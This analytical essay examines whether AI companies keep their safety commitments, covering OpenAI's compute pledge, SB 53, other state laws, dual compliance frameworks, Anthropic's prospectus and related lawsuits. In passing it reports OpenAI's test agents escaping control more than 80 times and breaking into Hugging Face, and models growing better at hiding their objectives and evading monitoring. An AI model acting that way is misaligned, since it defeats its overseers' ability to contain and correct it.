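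OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its literal promise, and may still do so. But it gave its researchers and the public good reason to expect that the Superalignment team would get a large amount of computing power, and the team apparently did not get it. In Scanlon's terms, that is at least a failure of due care. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how much of the 2023 computing power it has used for the promised purpose, and on which projects.

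### Promises that companies kept

Some companies have kept promises that required real work. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are one example. These companies acted without waiting for proof of danger. But they could still release their models, so they gave up much less than they would have by holding them back.

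OpenAI and Anthropic also let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. This is better evidence of good faith than most of the White House results, because an outside tester can find things that a company would rather not know or publish, and because fourteen other signers could not show that they had done anything similar.

Critics sometimes describe a kept promise as though the company had broken it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, grades the company on its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The website says OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because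 nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

That is a reasonable criticism of the agreement, which asked for only one new director, but it is not evidence that OpenAI fails to keep its agreements. The foundation did what it had promised, on time, even if the appointment was a publicity move during an uproar over safety, as the website also suspects.

Anthropic has made its record easier to check with a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. The page is easy to maintain and the company chooses what to put on it, so it does not prove that Anthropic has kept its word, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute. Wang and colleagues disputed some of other companies' claims. Salesforce, for instance, credited itself with rewarding people who find flaws, but did not say that the rewards covered its AI systems.

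### What the scores leave out

Both studies count a company's silence as a failure. Only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. A zero for protecting model weights may mean that a company has poor security, or that it does not want to reveal its security measures to potential thieves. The need for secrecy does not fully excuse a zero, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points by publishing some of their practices. Still, the 17% average for this commitment is better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how secure they are.

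Relying on companies' own publications can also make the companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues excluded journalism and leaks, so the reports about Superalignment could not affect OpenAI's score. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research although it had disbanded the team that year. The company was still doing other safety research, so this is not strictly a mistake, but the point does not show whether it was doing more or less than before. Meta similarly received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

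The SaferAI grades have a different limitation, since they measure whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is good. A company can score well for having a clear danger threshold and still set it so high that no model will reach it in time. The grades also don't depend on what the company does afterwards. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although it promised in its framework to share test results.

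Rankings also change with the questions asked. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more detail about how a catastrophe might happen and about monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The first ranking is more useful for learning what Meta has promised, and the second for learning how it behaves.

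Finally, no score can show whether a company would keep a promise whose condition has never been met. Most promises to halt work or withhold a model are of this kind. OpenAI's Critical threshold is one of the few conditions that have been met, and people can still argue about whether the company did everything its framework required. Keeping a few such promises would not settle the matter either, because a company that would break one in four still has a 42% chance of keeping the first three.

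A company can also remove a safety threshold around the time one of its models exceeds it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. xAI was entitled to revise a draft and may have had a technical reason. But because the thresholds were gone, someone who assessed xAI against only the final version would find no broken promise.

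## What changes when a false or broken statement is illegal

xAI dropped its thresholds in 2025 without having to explain why. Since January 2026, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has had to publish the change within 30 days, with its reasons. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes this duty. The company may still drop the threshold. The law mainly governs whether companies follow their frameworks and describe them truthfully, and leaves them largely free to choose what they promise.

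### California's rules

SB 53 treats promises and assertions differently. An analysis by the California Legislature notes that a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is therefore a legal duty if it appears in that framework, but not if it appears only in an executive's essay.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, wherever it makes them. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

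Legislators exempted false statements made in good faith if they were also reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. A head of safety who honestly believed that a model was harmless, but had never tested it, would probably meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition.

A company must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a large developer must include in its report the results of the risk assessments it made under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.

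The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set it at $10 million, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of that size would hardly stop a company from releasing a profitable model, although the bad publicity might.

The state also has no routine way to discover violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

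The reporting rules don't cover some serious events. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), though a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

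OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. This request is better evidence of a change of mind than a general call for regulation would be, because the new rule would have covered OpenAI's own conduct. The evidence is weaker, though, because the public already knew about the break-in and OpenAI's rivals would have to follow the rule too.

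### Other ways a statement acquires legal force

| Law | What it adds | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 | The state |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | A "state-of-the-art" framework for companies that sign the code | The European Commission |
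| Consumer-protection law | A ban on deceiving customers | Mainly state attorneys general |
| Securities law | A ban on misleading investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that a first violation of New York's rules can cost $1 million. The Illinois audits address the lack of verification in California's law and are the first that any state has required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). In June, OpenAI proposed writing all three state laws into federal law, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes.

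The European code comes closest to regulating what a company promises. It defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research and practice, "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025), so a company could breach the code by faithfully following a weak framework. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act.

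Companies can face larger penalties under consumer law than under SB 53. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If a court treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

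Securities law also covers some statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. "We believe the risk is low" could be misleading if the company had hardly investigated the risk and didn't say so. This rule comes close to testing whether a statement tracks the truth, since a company that had hardly investigated would probably say the same thing if the risk were high.

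### Puffery

American courts generally do not let people sue over "puffery", meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. Shareholders of the health insurer Cigna sued after regulators found serious failures in its compliance with Medicare rules, citing statements about integrity in its code of ethics. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the claim and called those statements a textbook example of puffery.

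"We take safety seriously" is probably puffery too. "We monitor every training run in which a model uses tools" is not, because a court could examine the records and find a run that nobody monitored. The specific statement gives readers more information, but it also gives the company's opponents more grounds to sue, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer the vague one.

The doctrine sensibly keeps customers from suing over every slogan and spares judges from deciding what counts as taking safety seriously. It does careful readers little harm, because they learn nothing from such slogans. The harm comes when a company replaces a precise statement with a vague one and most readers don't notice.

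Context can turn vague words into a factual claim. "Our safeguards are robust" may be puffery on its own, but is easier to challenge if it introduces a list of safeguards the company doesn't have.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May as its framework under the law. Forlini (2026) described the accusation and the company's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

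In the framework, OpenAI names four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It sorts models into three risk tiers. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can do complex tasks but falls short of human experts. A Tier 2 model matches experts and can reliably evade monitoring. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and its developers could not reliably tell whether it was escaping their control.

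OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any risk. OpenAI instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, the scale on which Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. The Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers got no rating for the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent.

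OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

That is a good answer on cyberattacks, because Tier 3 and Critical are defined in almost the same words, so anyone who compared the two documents could work out Astra's tier. On loss of control it is a poor answer, because readers had no equivalent rating to work from.

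The framework's wording gives OpenAI another possible defence. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the accusation is weakest there. The definitions also leave a gap, because a model that works as well as a human expert but cannot reliably evade monitoring fits neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2.

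But OpenAI also writes, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for loss of control, it had a result, and SB 53 requires companies to publish the results of catastrophic-risk assessments made under their frameworks. If it did not, its description of its process was wrong. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by including a short table in each system card, with a row explaining why a model fitted no tier.

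The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks but had not applied all the safeguards that the Midas Project thought the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release (Fortune).

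California is not known to have penalised OpenAI over either complaint, but it has acted on the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The suit is partly about what OpenAI told the public. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments while its agents were escaping and it missed or ignored the signs. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports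 that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices. Either remedy could cost the company much more than $1 million.

OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI company has found. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His point about the industry is fair, but a company's assurances about a problem can be false even if its competitors have the same problem.

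According to the complaint, the investigation has already led OpenAI to admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### One framework for the law and another for the public

Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a legal framework alongside their better-known voluntary one. OpenAI's two documents overlap, but they differ on some important points.

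| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Loss of control | No category of its own | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Named as a risk, with no tiers |
| Response to the gravest danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy until safeguards reduce the risk enough |

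The framework that SB 53 makes binding on OpenAI covers two risks that the company's voluntary policy does not track. But it is less strict, since the demand to halt development appears in the voluntary policy. If OpenAI ignored that demand, it would break its own policy, but the state would find it harder to prove a breach of the binding framework.

OpenAI made the separation because it wants to go beyond the law in places and use its own definitions of catastrophic risk. This is a respectable reason, since a company might write fewer ambitious statements if each one became a legal duty.

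Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. That voluntary policy contained the promise to pause, which Anthropic replaced two months later with conditional delays in the same document.

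In both pairs, the legal document describes how the company assesses and reduces risk, while the voluntary one contains its most striking statements about stopping. The public may remember those statements and assume that the law now enforces them. A company could prevent this by marking each voluntary promise that its legal framework also contains.

The ban on false statements narrows the gap a little, because it applies to anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, including in its voluntary policy. Anthropic could break the law by claiming in that policy to have a safeguard that it knew did not exist, but probably not by promising to build one and later changing its mind, unless it had never meant to build it.

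### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the total (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot.

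They were reading the same document with different expectations. A warning of human extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus but routine for Anthropic.

| Subject | Essays, policy and public statements | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". |
| Slowing down | Amodei wants companies to slow down together, and the policy keeps two conditional delays. | Anthropic will have embedded evaluators but will not slow down alone, by Mowshowitz's reading. |
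| AI that improves itself | Amodei proposes a legal speed limit. | It is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it, by Mowshowitz's reading. |
| Losing revenue | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and its first policy promised finances that could survive a pause. | The Pentagon dispute could drive customers away. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates what it would give up for safety. |

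The length of a prospectus's risk section is weak evidence of danger, because companies have good legal reasons to warn of too much. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive, but they can hardly sue because a disaster listed in the prospectus never happened. A company will therefore list a danger whether it thinks the chance is 20% or 0.2%.

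Warning investors that something might happen does not protect a company if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this ground. Alphabet had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed.

Some of Anthropic's warnings are more specific than the law's incentives alone would explain. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". A company could protect itself legally with a more general warning. The admission matches what METR's reviewers concluded about Anthropic's methods in October, so investors and safety researchers received similar accounts.

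The prospectus is most useful as evidence of whether Anthropic plans to slow down. Investors would want to know about any serious plan to give up a large part of the company's revenue, and they could sue if Anthropic hid one. If Mowshowitz has read the document correctly, its muted discussion of such sacrifices is evidence that Anthropic has no firm plan to make them. The evidence is limited because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against the public interest, and its lawyers may think that this status is already enough warning to investors.

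The essays and the prospectus don't contradict each other about slowing down, because Amodei never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. They are harder to reconcile on AI that improves itself, which the essays describe as something to restrain and the prospectus describes as something the company needs. An executive can sincerely want limits on how fast all companies develop AI and still move fast until those limits exist. But someone who read only the essays would underestimate how much Anthropic's business depends on moving fast.

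Anthropic has also made a long pause more expensive. Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, about six times as much. The payments may be spread over many years, and Anthropic may be able to renegotiate some of them, but it would have to keep paying during a pause.

The document is a poor guide to harms that fall on other people. Chakravorti complains that they appear in it only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how the company's products could harm everyone else. The complaint is fair, but it is a complaint about securities law, which is meant to protect people who buy shares.

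### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company, claiming it had deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning its original mission as a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury decided he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

The verdict left open whether OpenAI's founding statements were enforceable, so the case is not proof that such statements bind nobody, or that OpenAI kept its word. The practical lesson is that when a company drifts from its mission over many years, someone who relied on that mission may lose the right to sue before the change is obvious.

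A state can also protect a charity's mission by negotiating. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated concessions that he said would protect its charitable assets and ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The state obtained them while OpenAI still needed its cooperation, whereas Musk had given his money years earlier and had little left to bargain with.

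### Whether penalties make companies promise less

Suppose a company can make a specific promise, which readers value at 5, or a vague one, which they value at 3. Nobody can prove a breach of the vague promise. A reliable company has a 5% chance of breaking the specific promise, and an unreliable one 20%. The table shows what each company gains from the specific promise after subtracting the expected penalty.

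| Penalty for a breach | Reliable company | Unreliable company | Who makes the specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | Only the reliable company |
| 60 | 2 | −7 | Neither |

With a moderate penalty, only the reliable company makes the specific promise, so readers can identify it, but if the penalty is very large, both companies make the vague promise and readers learn nothing. The result also depends on how much readers value the vague promise. If they valued it at 1 instead of 3, the reliable company would still make the specific promise at a penalty of 60.

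A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Anthropic evidently sees some danger in speaking openly, since it warns investors that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". But that warning appears within a very long discussion of risk. SB 53 also limits companies' ability to stay silent by requiring a report with each new model. Its exemption for reasonable mistakes protects a company that speaks carefully and turns out to be wrong.

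There are signs that promises have become vaguer. OpenAI's legal framework contains more hedges about loss of control than the Midas Project's complaint would suggest, and OpenAI wrote it three months after the dispute over its earlier wording. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having learned to be careful, but the science of measuring loss of control is also immature, so an honest author would hedge too. The law is less likely to explain Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause, because Karnofsky began pressing for that change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53.

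For now, the penalties are probably too small and uncertain to deter companies from making safety statements. The Illinois audits could change this by making breaches easier to find. A company that expects an audit has more reason to follow its framework, but also more reason to remove commitments it might not keep. Legislators could prevent such removals by specifying what a framework must contain, such as a published rating for every named risk. They would then have to decide which ratings are meaningful, and even the companies have not settled that for loss of control.
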